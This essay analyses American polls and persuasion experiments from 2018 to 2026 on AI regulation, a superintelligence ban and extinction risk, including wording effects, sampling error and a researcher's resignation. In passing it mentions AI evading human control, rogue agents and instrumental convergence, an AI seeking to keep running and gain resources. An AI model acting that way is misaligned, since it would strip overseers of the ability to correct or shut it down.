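A campaign group can get a favourable result without being dishonest, by choosing what to ask. The Future of Life Institute put its question on prohibiting superintelligence under the heading "Keeping Humans in Charge", which hints at the right answer. The AI Policy Institute writes that its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached", but the choice it offered between no regulation, guardrails and a ban mentioned no drawbacks of regulation. The guardrails option named bioweapons, while the no-regulation option didn't mention innovation, growth or China. The 78% support for guardrails is therefore close to a best case.

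The institute did include objections in other questions, and the result held up fairly well. Across eight questions about federal oversight, support ranged from 59% to 78% and was at least two and a half times the opposition in each. Support was lowest, at 59%, for letting government experts test new models for national security risks, after respondents had read critics' warnings about government influence and slower American development. Mandatory safety tests before release got 71% support, although that question also included opponents' arguments. The questions differ in both the policy proposed and the wording, so the range doesn't isolate the effect of wording.

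Democrats and Republicans differed by only five points on whether they preferred guardrails to no regulation, but age made a larger difference. Among voters aged 18 to 34, 50% preferred required government review to a voluntary process, compared with 65% of all voters.

Pollsters that aren't running advocacy campaigns also find majority support for regulation. Annenberg found in summer 2026 that 68% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, 22% about the right amount and 8% too much. Even among Republicans, 58% said too little. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% called it very important for the country to establish guardrails for AI.

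A poll's sponsor therefore makes little difference to results on regulation, but it may affect results on a halt. The only majorities for a halt in the table come from the Future of Life Institute and the AI Policy Institute, while Quinnipiac and CBS News found that people preferred slowing down. However, the polls offered different options, and the AI Policy Institute also published the least favourable result for a ban, which suggests its pollsters were not trying to produce support for one.

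### What would people give up?

Support for regulation barely drops when pollsters mention that it will slow AI down. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed. When Fox News asked 1,002 registered voters in May 2026 what regulation should put first, 80% chose protecting the public and 19% chose promoting innovation, as Balara (2026) reports in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 adults in summer 2025. They were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still backed five proposals for regulating AI.

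These are weak tests of what people would sacrifice. Most respondents already think AI is moving too fast, so a warning that regulation will slow it down may sound to them like a benefit. A harder question would name a specific loss, such as a cancer drug arriving ten years later. People might care about that loss, since 58% in the Future of Life Institute's survey thought that ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, though 66% thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to. Respondents rated these benefits and risks separately, so their answers don't show which they would put first.

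AP-NORC's questions about priorities have the same limitation, since respondents could call everything important. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Most gave that rating to growing the economy, about half to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. Keeping AI under control clearly matters to more people than competing with China does, but we don't know how many would accept lower growth in exchange for human control.

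President Trump has objected to slowing AI development because China might gain an advantage. Many Americans, though not a majority, also place high importance on US leadership in AI. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults in June for *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). It found that 43% thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, 34% thought it somewhat important, and 22% thought it not too important or not at all important. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to consider it extremely or very important (54% compared with 34%).

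Only 12% of Pew's respondents thought the United States was ahead of China in AI, while 36% thought China was ahead and a third were not sure. A warning that a pause would end America's lead may therefore puzzle the many voters who don't think the country has one. It could still persuade them if they want the country to catch up.

In December 2025, Fox News asked voters to choose between a careful approach to AI that manages the risks to the country and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten preferred the careful approach and two in ten preferred rapid progress. This is a better test, though the careful option mentioned only the benefit of caution and not its possible downside. It would be interesting to see how many voters would still choose that option if it included the words "even if China builds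 superintelligence first".

People can want their country both to lead in AI and to regulate it, and many older Americans seem to want both. Pew found that 56% of people aged 65 and over considered American leadership highly important, compared with 26% of adults under 30. Older voters were also more supportive of regulation in the Fox News poll of May 2026, where 88% of them put protecting the public first, compared with 66% of voters under 30.

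Rivalry with China can even increase support for restrictions. The AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026) describes a separate June survey of 1,023 likely voters. Two-thirds ranked keeping powerful AI away from America's adversaries above faster innovation, and 64% would restrict sales of advanced chips when national security requires it. A politician who dislikes China can use these results to argue for tighter rules, but a ban on selling chips to a rival would not stop American companies from building superintelligence.

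International agreements are less popular. After reading that China might continue without restrictions, 55% of respondents in the main AI Policy Institute survey supported working with other countries on shared safety standards, and 26% were opposed. Among Republicans, the split was 49% to 33%. Voters in a Fox News poll in May divided almost evenly, with 51% for coordinating with other countries and 49% for acting independently. Six in ten Democrats wanted coordination, while six in ten Republicans wanted the US to act alone. This is a difficulty for ControlAI, which wants an international ban, because many voters who favor restraint may oppose the treaty it would need.

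### A mandate for prohibition or for safety rules?

The Future of Life Institute sees a "clear mandate" in its 2025 results for cautious development under strong, independent oversight. Supporters of prohibition can go further and argue that a conditional ban is still a ban until someone meets the condition. A law on the terms that 69% of voters accepted in February would stop companies from building superintelligence now, because there is no scientific consensus that they can do it safely. Supporters can also argue that the realistic choice is between a ban and no regulation. In June 2026, government experts were testing new models by agreement with the companies, though no law required it. If Congress never passes the guardrails that most voters prefer, their next choice is a ban, which beat no regulation by 63% to 17%.

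The AI Policy Institute reads that 63% as a rejection of unregulated AI more than a call for prohibition. Its case is stronger on what people prefer than on what they would accept. When pollsters offered a milder option, only 21% chose the ban and 30% chose to stop. If a candidate campaigned for a ban, an opponent could propose guardrails, and the candidate would then be defending the position that lost 66% to 21%. The public would accept a halt in some circumstances, but these polls don't show that most people are asking for one.

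Still, the majority chose something stricter than "ordinary safety rules". The guardrails in the survey have to prevent AI from evading human control, and Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody knows how to do that for superintelligence. If they are right, a regulator who took the rule seriously would have to refuse permission to build it, and voters who rejected the ban would get something close to one. If researchers can instead show that such systems are safe, the temporary ban would end and its supporters would get regulated development. Much of the choice between the two policies therefore depends on whether superintelligence can be controlled, a technical question that voters could not be expected to answer in any of these polls.

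## Did opinion move as the warnings reached more people?

If most people accept the case against superintelligence once they hear it, opinion should shift as the warnings spread. The warnings suddenly reached a very large audience in September 2026, so polls from before and after that month can test that prediction if pollsters asked the same question both times.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and explained why on X. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). He accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios reported that the post had over 110 million views.

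Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, then backed him in public. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," Hubinger wrote. He put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. CBS, the BBC and the Guardian covered the story. Many people called the post a public relations disaster or a calculated use of fear as marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion.

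Hubinger's estimate was not unusual among AI researchers. Axios noted that Hinton had given odds of 10–20%, Elon Musk had gone as high as 20%, and Amodei had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. People were shocked to learn that the builders of AI routinely discuss such numbers. Inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for deep uncertainty about something unprecedented. Axios compared giving such odds to Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

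The news therefore reported insiders' fear more than their reasons for it. Someone who saw only the headlines could still have no idea why a computer program would resist being switched off. That makes the episode a better test of Soares's claim, that listeners take their cue from how seriously experts speak, than of ControlAI's claim about what an honest conversation can do.

The 110 million views also came from fewer than 110 million people, because X counts a view each time a post appears on a user's screen, so one person can add several. Many of the users were outside the United States. But a lot of people who never saw the post must have heard about it on the news.

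### How big must a change be?

Suppose that exactly half of Americans agree with some statement in both spring and autumn, and that a pollster questions 1,300 of them at random each time. Neither poll will come out at exactly 50%, because luck decides who ends up in the sample. The typical size of the miss, called the standard error, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,300) = 0.0139, or about 1.4 percentage points.

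A comparison of two polls includes both misses, so the standard error of the gap is larger:

√(1.39² + 1.39²) = 1.96 points.

When opinion hasn't changed, the gap stays within 1.96 standard errors 95% of the time. The standard error here also happens to be about 1.96 points, which puts the limit at 3.8 points, so a change of less than about 4 points may be due to chance alone.

Real polls are noisier than this because their results are weighted. Weighting makes some respondents count more than others, so chance in who is picked has a larger effect on the result. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reports that weighting raised the variance in its summer 2026 survey to 1.67 times that of a simple random sample. Its 1,320 respondents therefore gave about as much precision as 790 people drawn at random, which raises the threshold from 3.8 to about 5 points.

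Annenberg asked several questions in both February–March and June–July 2026. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 48.9% to 60.6%. The 95% range for that change runs from 6.9 to 16.6 points, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the rise. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 41.9% to 39.5%, but the range for that change runs from a fall of 7.2 points to a rise of 2.4, so it isn't good evidence that Americans became more positive about AI.

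Questioning the same people twice measures change more precisely, because a sample that happens to be unusually gloomy in spring will be just as gloomy in summer, and the sampling error mostly cancels out. When Annenberg looked only at the 1,241 people who took part in both rounds, the range for data centres narrowed to between 9.0 and 16.1 points. Individual answers changed more than the averages did. The correlation between people's two answers about AI's effect on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept their relative position, so a fair number must have moved in each direction.

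These thresholds apply to one question at a time. A pollster who repeats twenty questions on which nobody has changed their mind should expect about one to cross the threshold by chance, and that one is likely to make the headline.

### Polls before and after the resignation

The Quinnipiac University Poll offers the cleanest comparison. It asked in March and again in September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. The share who said more harm went from 55% to 53%, while the share who said more good stayed at 34%. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points, including the effect of weighting. If September's margin was similar, a change would need to be about 4.7 points to be distinguishable from sampling error, and the true change in the "more harm" share could be anything from a fall of nearly 7 points to a rise of nearly 3. Coxon's post and everything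 around it did not produce a large shift in opinion on this question.

A smaller effect could easily go undetected. Suppose a fifth of American adults followed the story closely, 45% of them did not already expect more harm than good, and the story changed the minds of a quarter of those. That would be a great success for a week of news, but it would raise the national figure by only 0.20 × 0.45 × 0.25, or just over 2 points, which is well within the noise.

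The question may also have been the wrong one to ask, because someone could believe that superintelligence might kill everyone in ten years and still expect AI to be useful at work until then. SmarterArticles reports that in an October 2025 YouGov survey for Yahoo News, 53% of 1,770 Americans said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, while 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. The survey also suggests that Coxon's warning told many people something they were already willing to say to a pollster. This challenges campaigners who think the public has not heard about the risk, and it leaves less room for any warning to increase concern.

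YouGov, by contrast, announced after a poll of 18–21 September that Americans' concerns about AI were "rising quickly". It also reported growing worry in Britain after a week of warnings, in *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. These findings need not contradict Quinnipiac's. YouGov's American poll asked how serious AI's risks are, and people can come to see those risks as more serious without changing their minds about AI in their daily lives. The rise YouGov reported also may not have begun with Coxon.

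Polls that asked similar questions at different times give only a rough picture of whether opinion moved. Quinnipiac found in March that 80% of Americans were concerned about AI, and in September that 73% were concerned that it could threaten human survival. The second question was narrower, so the 7-point difference doesn't show that concern fell. On the speed of development, a Fox News survey in January found that 59% thought AI was moving too quickly, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*. Pew found 63% in February, and AP-NORC found 64% in late September. These results show no sign of a surge, but the three pollsters offered different answer choices, which could hide one.

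The baseline for salience is the 6% of voters who put AI among their two top issues in The Argument's poll of May and June. If Coxon's post made people take an existing belief more seriously, that share should have risen even if the share who thought extinction likely (27%) did not. Salience is probably the more valuable measure for campaigners.

Labow reports that AP-NORC's interviews ended on 28 September, twenty days after the resignation. Polls taken that soon can measure an immediate reaction but not whether it lasted. The effect may have faded by November or grown as politicians took up the subject.

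### From 2018 to 2026

Early surveys are a poor starting point for a trend. In June 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, working with the University of Oxford, asked 2,000 Americans about machines that could do almost all economically relevant work better than a typical human. About 12% expected the result to be extremely bad, possibly human extinction. The 12% and Quinnipiac's 73% don't show a trend, because expecting an outcome is very different from being concerned that it could happen.

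Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* explains that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI is rare because most surveys cover only one point in time. YouGov has two of the few long series, one on workers' fear of automation and the other on whether people think robots will ever be more intelligent than humans. Neither measures whether people think AI might kill anyone. The most useful shorter series come from YouGov, Quinnipiac, Gallup (2026) and Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

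| What Americans said | Results over time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37% (2021), 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 50% (2025) | Pew Research Center |
| AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) | Gallup |
| AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) | Quinnipiac University Poll |
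| AI's effects on society will be negative | 34% (December 2024), 40% (March 2025), 47% (June 2025) | YouGov |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race | 37% (March 2025), 43% (June 2025) | YouGov |
| The same, liberals only | 42% (2023), 61% (September 2026) | YouGov |
| The same, conservatives only | 45% (2023), 44% (September 2026) | YouGov |
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 69% (April 2025), 74% (March 2026) | Quinnipiac University Poll |

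Among the questions put to all Americans, Pew's shows the biggest jump, between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and the one-sentence statement on extinction followed in May 2023. Because people encountered a capable chatbot and heard many warnings in the same few months, the poll can't separate the effects of the two. Pew's figure then stayed near 50% for two years, and its June 2026 results by party suggest a total in the low fifties.

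Gallup's figure fell and then recovered, and in 2026 it was almost exactly where it had been in 2023. Concern about extinction also seems to have dipped, even though the warnings continued. In 2023 it was in the low to mid forties, in percentage terms, among both liberals and conservatives, and by March 2025 it was 37% among the whole public. Perhaps fear fades when news coverage declines, or perhaps two years of using chatbots for homework and emails made the danger seem remote. Either explanation would suggest that one wave of publicity is unlikely to change opinion lastingly.

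The 6-point rebound to 43% in June 2025 only just counts as a change. YouGov gives that poll a margin of error of about 4 points. If the March poll had the same margin, the difference between the two would have to exceed about 5.7 points to count. YouGov's 41% from early 2026 doesn't belong in this series because that question didn't name AI.

Between 2023 and September 2026, concern about extinction rose by 19 points among liberals but not among conservatives. Some of the liberals' change may have come before Coxon resigned, since nothing shows that it all happened that month. If conservatives heard the same warnings, many were unpersuaded. They may also have heard less about the subject, or heard it from people they distrust. Trump voters, for example, may not trust Bernie Sanders, who has proposed a ban on superintelligence.

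Comparing answers to different questions can produce large false trends. Belief in AI doom probably did not halve in the eight months between Yahoo's poll in October 2025, which found 53%, and The Argument's the following June, which found 27%. The gap more likely arose because "destroy humanity" covers disasters short of extinction, and because the two pollsters offered different answer choices to different samples.

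A similar mix-up may explain conflicting accounts of research by the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that works on public awareness of AI. A forum post said the foundation had found that worry about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, but the foundation's own staff write that worry held near 60%. The staff are closer to the data. Gallup did record a decline between 2023 and 2025, but of only 9 points. The 36% probably comes from a different question or a different group of people. Unless the 67% and the 36% come from the same question, they are not good evidence that worry fell.

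### Books, films and online videos

Campaigners have also tried to spread the case themselves, in far more detail than a resignation post can. In summer 2025, 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, released a video about the *AI 2027* scenario that drew millions of views on YouTube. Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out that September and became a New York Times bestseller. *The AI Doc*, a documentary about the hopes and fears surrounding AI, opened in American cinemas in March 2026. ControlAI's advertisements serve the same purpose.

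No national poll could detect the direct effect of a book. A book on this subject would do extremely well to reach 270,000 American readers, about 0.1% of the country's adults. Even if all of them had been unconcerned and changed their minds, the share of adults who are concerned would rise by only 0.1 points. Online videos reach more people, but if ten million different American adults watched one and it persuaded one million of them, the share would rise by about 0.4 points, still too little for a poll of 1,300 people to detect.

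The indirect effects could be much larger, because journalists and politicians read books and pass on what they learn. But opinion didn't clearly move in response to the warnings. In YouGov's polls, the share of Americans who expected AI to harm society rose by 13 points between December 2024 and June 2025, before the book and the video existed. The documentary opened just after Quinnipiac's March interviews, and answers to the harm question had barely changed by September. Views and sales indicate how many people a campaign may have reached, but measuring its effect requires comparing those people with similar people it didn't reach.

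### Jobs, power bills and rogue agents

Over the same years, Americans found other reasons to dislike AI. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. That 14-point rise was larger than the 11-point rise in the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Among employed people, the share worried that AI would make their own jobs obsolete rose from 21% to 30%.

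Even job fears show no consistent trend. In February 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 63% of Americans expected fewer jobs, with no significant change since September 2025. If both pollsters are right, most of the rise Quinnipiac found had happened by that September. YouGov also found that the share of workers who thought AI would cut jobs in their own industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025. People seem to have become more pessimistic about the labour market in general but less worried about their own industry, though Quinnipiac's figures on obsolete jobs conflict with this.

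People also worry about electricity. In a poll cited by RealClearPolling, 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern and 24% named blackouts, against 21% for job losses. Only 12% would support a data centre that added $50 to monthly energy bills. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 72% of those who opposed a local data centre gave electricity costs as a reason, though the only other reasons they could choose were water and noise.

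Several other events could also have affected opinion in September 2026. Ortutay and Sanders report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) that, besides the warnings about rogue AI agents, leaders of AI companies were themselves calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, and data centres had become prominent in major election races. Anyone who became more worried that month had several reasons to, and most of those reasons would have existed without Coxon.

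If the case against superintelligence had been winning people over, fear of extinction should have grown faster than other fears about AI. Between March and June 2025, the share of people concerned about extinction rose by 6 points in YouGov's polls, but the shares who were very concerned about deepfakes, dependence on technology, lost creativity and less face-to-face contact each rose by 5. The same people answered all the questions, so the increases may only reflect a gloomier sample in June. If the change was real, it looks like people became more worried about AI in general, including extinction.

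Opinion can shift a lot when an issue affects people's own lives, as it did on data centres. In Annenberg's surveys, opposition to them rose over four months of 2026 from 57% to 69% among Democrats, from 39% to 54% among Republicans, and from 41% to 57% among people aged 65 and over. Concern about extinction, by contrast, grew among liberals over three years but not among conservatives. It would take a randomised experiment to find out whether conservatives never heard the argument or heard it and were unmoved, because national polls can't show which.

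## Does hearing the case for danger change minds?

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including the United States, China and India, and found that people who know more about AI are more supportive of regulating it. Learning about AI may increase support for regulation, but it's also possible that people who already distrust AI read more about it. Or a third factor, such as an interest in politics, may make people both better informed and more supportive of regulation.

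In other surveys, people who know more don't consistently worry more. In the Clearer Thinking survey, self-rated knowledge of AI didn't predict concern, even when Travis M., in *Study Report*, tested for a curved relationship. But only 11 of the 403 participants claimed either expertise or complete ignorance, so the survey provides little evidence about people at the extremes. Hedrih (2026), in *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, describes a study in which people more familiar with technology took a more favourable view of AI's large-scale effects. The results probably differ partly because the surveys measured different kinds of knowledge.

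People can also support a halt without having thought of the danger themselves. The Existential Risk Observatory reports in *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* ("xrisk" is short for existential risk) that about 34% of Americans now name AI unprompted as a possible cause of human extinction, up from about 7% in December 2022. But in earlier studies, it found that some people who didn't name AI supported a government-mandated pause.

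Experimenters get around these problems by randomly choosing which participants see the argument and giving the rest something unrelated or nothing. Because the choice doesn't depend on anyone's temperament, politics or reading habits, the two groups should be about equally worried beforehand. If the group that saw the argument is more worried than the other afterwards, the cause must be either the argument or luck, and researchers can calculate how large a difference luck can produce with the same arithmetic they use to compare two polls.

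For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and asked them about "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal would try to keep running and gain resources. About 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Experts who knew the idea better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, although the correlation was weak (−0.23, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Field suggests that some sceptics may not know the research.

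Field then randomly assigned the experts to read one of four short texts. Three were warnings, including one by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook, and the fourth was a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. None of the texts changed beliefs much. Only 87 people took part in the experiment, about 22 per text, so it could have detected only a large effect. Still, the correlation may have little to do with persuasion. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship, and they may have learned the vocabulary because they were already worried.

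### Five headlines about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three much larger online experiments, with 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and a third read about AI's benefits. The control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the style would be the same across groups. Participants answered the questions in the same sitting.

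The table compares people who read about extinction with the control group. The p-value is roughly the chance that luck alone would produce a difference at least that large. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and a few could have passed an unadjusted test by luck.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference from control group | Adjusted p-value |
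|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| The same | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| The same | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| The same | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| The same | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
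| The same | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| The same | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A difference of 0.28 on a five-point scale is equivalent to 28 of every 100 readers moving up one point and the rest not changing, which is a respectable effect for five headlines. The effect looks less certain on the ten-point scale, where the increase was only about half as large relative to the length of the scale and could easily have been due to chance.

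The question behind these figures was also rather loosely worded. People were asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each outcome, and a reader could come away thinking that AI is powerful enough to kill everyone without expecting it to happen. The researchers also came to suspect that people were confusing how probable a disaster was with how bad it would be. They added a separate question about what would happen within ten years, but the article gives no estimate of how the extinction headlines affected answers about catastrophe on that question.

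Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to test the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. The best evidence for that complaint came from their second experiment, in which readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower. In the third experiment, which had more people, there was a slight difference in the opposite direction. Hoes concludes in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that talking about distant dangers doesn't necessarily make people less alert to current ones. That seems right for individual readers, but warnings about extinction could still crowd out other topics on a newspaper's front page or in a parliament's timetable, where there is less room.

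People in the third experiment thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe, and more likely to cause them. This is awkward for ControlAI, which wants the public to worry about extinction specifically. Headlines can add some of that worry, but they don't make extinction people's main concern.

### Explainers, news clips and a talk

Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, reported a much larger effect from about three minutes of reading. After reading one of four short explainers, 79% of 100 Americans said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and about 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. One explainer used an analogy about a young business owner to explain superintelligence. Of those who read it, 52% said they were moderately or much more concerned. Wilson calls it "definitive" that people's views on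 these risks are easy to influence.

Wilson's study is not good evidence that reading a warning makes people more concerned. Everyone in the study read a warning, so there was no comparison group, and 20 of the 100 participants were Wilson's friends and family. Wilson also asked people how the text had affected them instead of measuring their concern before and after. Someone who has just read a page about catastrophe will probably feel that "more concerned" is the expected answer.

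For AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, Katja Grace and Nathan Young asked Americans to estimate the chance that advanced AI would make humanity extinct or substantially disempower it, showed each person one of eleven arguments, and then asked again. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. The average estimate rose by about 1.3%.

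Even that small rise may be due to chance. About 100 people moved up and 75 moved down. If each of those 175 had been equally likely to move either way, we would expect 87.5 to move up, with a standard error of √175 ÷ 2, or about 6.6 people. The observed 100 is 1.9 standard errors above that, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, introduced as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Respondents rated it the third most compelling, although it was among the worst at raising their estimates. Many respondents apparently call an argument compelling without taking in its content, which is another reason to distrust Wilson's 79%.

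In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven real news articles and videos on 50 Americans each, asking the same questions before and after. There was no control group. The average estimate of the chance of extinction rose by 11 points after Eliezer Yudkowsky's article in *Time*, which called for shutting down advanced AI development, and by about 4 after another *Time* article. After an *Economist* item, 52% of participants showed what the group calls higher awareness, compared with about 30% for two Fox News items. The group attributes this gap to trust in the outlet, but the content may also explain it, since one of the Fox items was about the White House's response to concerns about AI.

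"Awareness" here means that people ranked AI higher among the three most likely causes of extinction. Someone who has just watched a video about AI killing everyone will easily think of AI when asked, so this partly tests short-term memory. The group's first study, of 500 Americans and Dutch people, also used generous scoring. According to its *Paper summary*, any increase in a participant's estimate counted as an effect, while a decrease counted as no effect. Under that rule, Grace and Young could have reported that their arguments worked on 20% of people and ignored the 15% who moved in the opposite direction.

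*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* provides better evidence on policy, from a randomised experiment with 1,200 Americans that Johanna ran for a master's degree at Oxford. Three groups read an article about the danger, written in a fearful, hopeful or mixed tone, and a control group read none. The fearful article increased the share who rated the risk extremely high from 2% to 9%. All three articles raised support for a federal agency that would regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and the fearful one increased support for a six-month pause the most.

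Warnings can increase support for policies as well as belief in the danger. But Johanna urges caution because the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. A six-month pause is also a small request compared with a ban on superintelligence that might last for decades.

Recent experiments have mostly measured other outcomes, such as what people expect to happen and whether they are willing to act. In *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, people who had read a story about a possible military strike put the chance that the United States and China would ever mutually pause AI development at 19%, compared with 13% in the control group. The story made them think a pause was more likely, but it may not have made them want one more. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* notes that a British trial with 3,467 adults in March 2026 measured willingness to act.

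A short article may also be an unfair test of the awareness argument, since ControlAI says that honest conversations are what persuade people. The nearest thing to a test of that claim was an event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physics teacher Greg Kestin for another 35, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the survey answers 89 people gave both before and after the event when asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or something similarly permanent if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

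The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer, and the average rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Newcomers moved most. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine went up and none went down. Of the ten self-described experts, two went down and none went up. There was no control group, and an audience that starts out expecting about a 50% chance of catastrophe is hardly typical of voters.

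Before the talk, people who had heard a great deal about the danger gave about the same estimates as people who had heard little. This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the awareness argument, because if hearing the case raised belief permanently, the first group should have been more worried. The effect of what they had heard before may have worn off, or newcomers who choose to attend an evening talk about a book with that title may be unusually worried to begin with.

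### Why some people say no

In 2023, Rethink Priorities asked people whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk, and why. In this sample, 31.2% disagreed. The most common theme in their written reasons, found in 36% of answers, was that other problems matter more. Younger people who disagreed said this more often than older ones (43.3% compared with 27.8%), and climate change came up particularly often.

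Many objected to the statement's comparison of AI to pandemics and nuclear war. "It's not nuclear war bad," one person wrote. They might still support rules for AI, and different wording might have won some of them over.

Another 23.4% simply didn't believe AI would cause extinction, and 21.6% said it wasn't a threat yet. One respondent couldn't get Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to take dictation reliably and concluded that dangerous AI was a long way off. That conclusion was more natural in 2023 than it is now, so some of these people may have changed their minds without hearing any argument. Another 8.8% thought humans would stay in control, and the same share mentioned AI's benefits.

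The respondents had read a claim about extinction without the reasons for it, so their answers don't show how people respond to the full case. A longer explanation would address some of their objections. One person said they didn't understand why nobody could just switch off the computer, and the awareness argument applies to people like this. But someone who understands the danger and still thinks climate change is more urgent needs a different kind of persuasion.

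Some of Field's experts rejected the case after reading more of it. In written comments, they objected to predicting AI's future by extending past trends. "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events," one wrote. Repeating the argument won't do much to persuade people with these objections, though new evidence might.

Research on extinction in general suggests that people can want more done to prevent it without making it their top priority. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. The median American put the chance of human extinction this century, from any cause, at 5%. People thought preventing it deserved far more resources, but the chance would have to be around 30% before they would make it the very highest priority. Someone who started at 5% and moved up by the full 11 points after reading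 Yudkowsky's article would be at 16%, still well below that threshold. Reasoned arguments also did little in the studies to change how important people thought extinction was relative to other issues. These findings may help explain why so many voters in The Argument's poll thought extinction from AI likely but didn't rank AI among their top issues.

### A week later, after the other side has replied

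Almost everyone in these experiments heard one side of the case, but voters would also hear the counterarguments. In Grace and Young's first round, each argument came with a list of counterarguments. Of 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimate of the danger, seven raised it and 12 kept it the same. If the 28 who changed their estimates had been equally likely to raise or lower them, a split at least that lopsided would occur about once in 80 tries. When Grace and Young removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall.

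This was a small, informal poll, and people weren't randomly assigned to see counterarguments. Those who saw them took part in a different round from those who didn't. But if the result holds up, a campaign could persuade a live audience and still lose the public debate. Soares's audience became more worried even after hearing objections, but he was there to answer them. Campaigners can't count on having that chance when a voter sees an industry advertisement.

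Nearly all of these researchers measured opinions within minutes of the reading, so they couldn't see how long the effects lasted. There is some evidence from a related subject that such effects can last for days. Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv hired more than 1,500 American workers for online tasks, some of which involved reading experts' comments on the likely effects of AI. Days later, those who had read about benefits were more supportive of using AI in government decisions, and those who had read about risks were less supportive, according to King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026). This held even when the information contradicted their earlier beliefs. But few people have firm views on a question as modest as whether a computer should help to allocate welfare payments, and a few days is much shorter than an election campaign.

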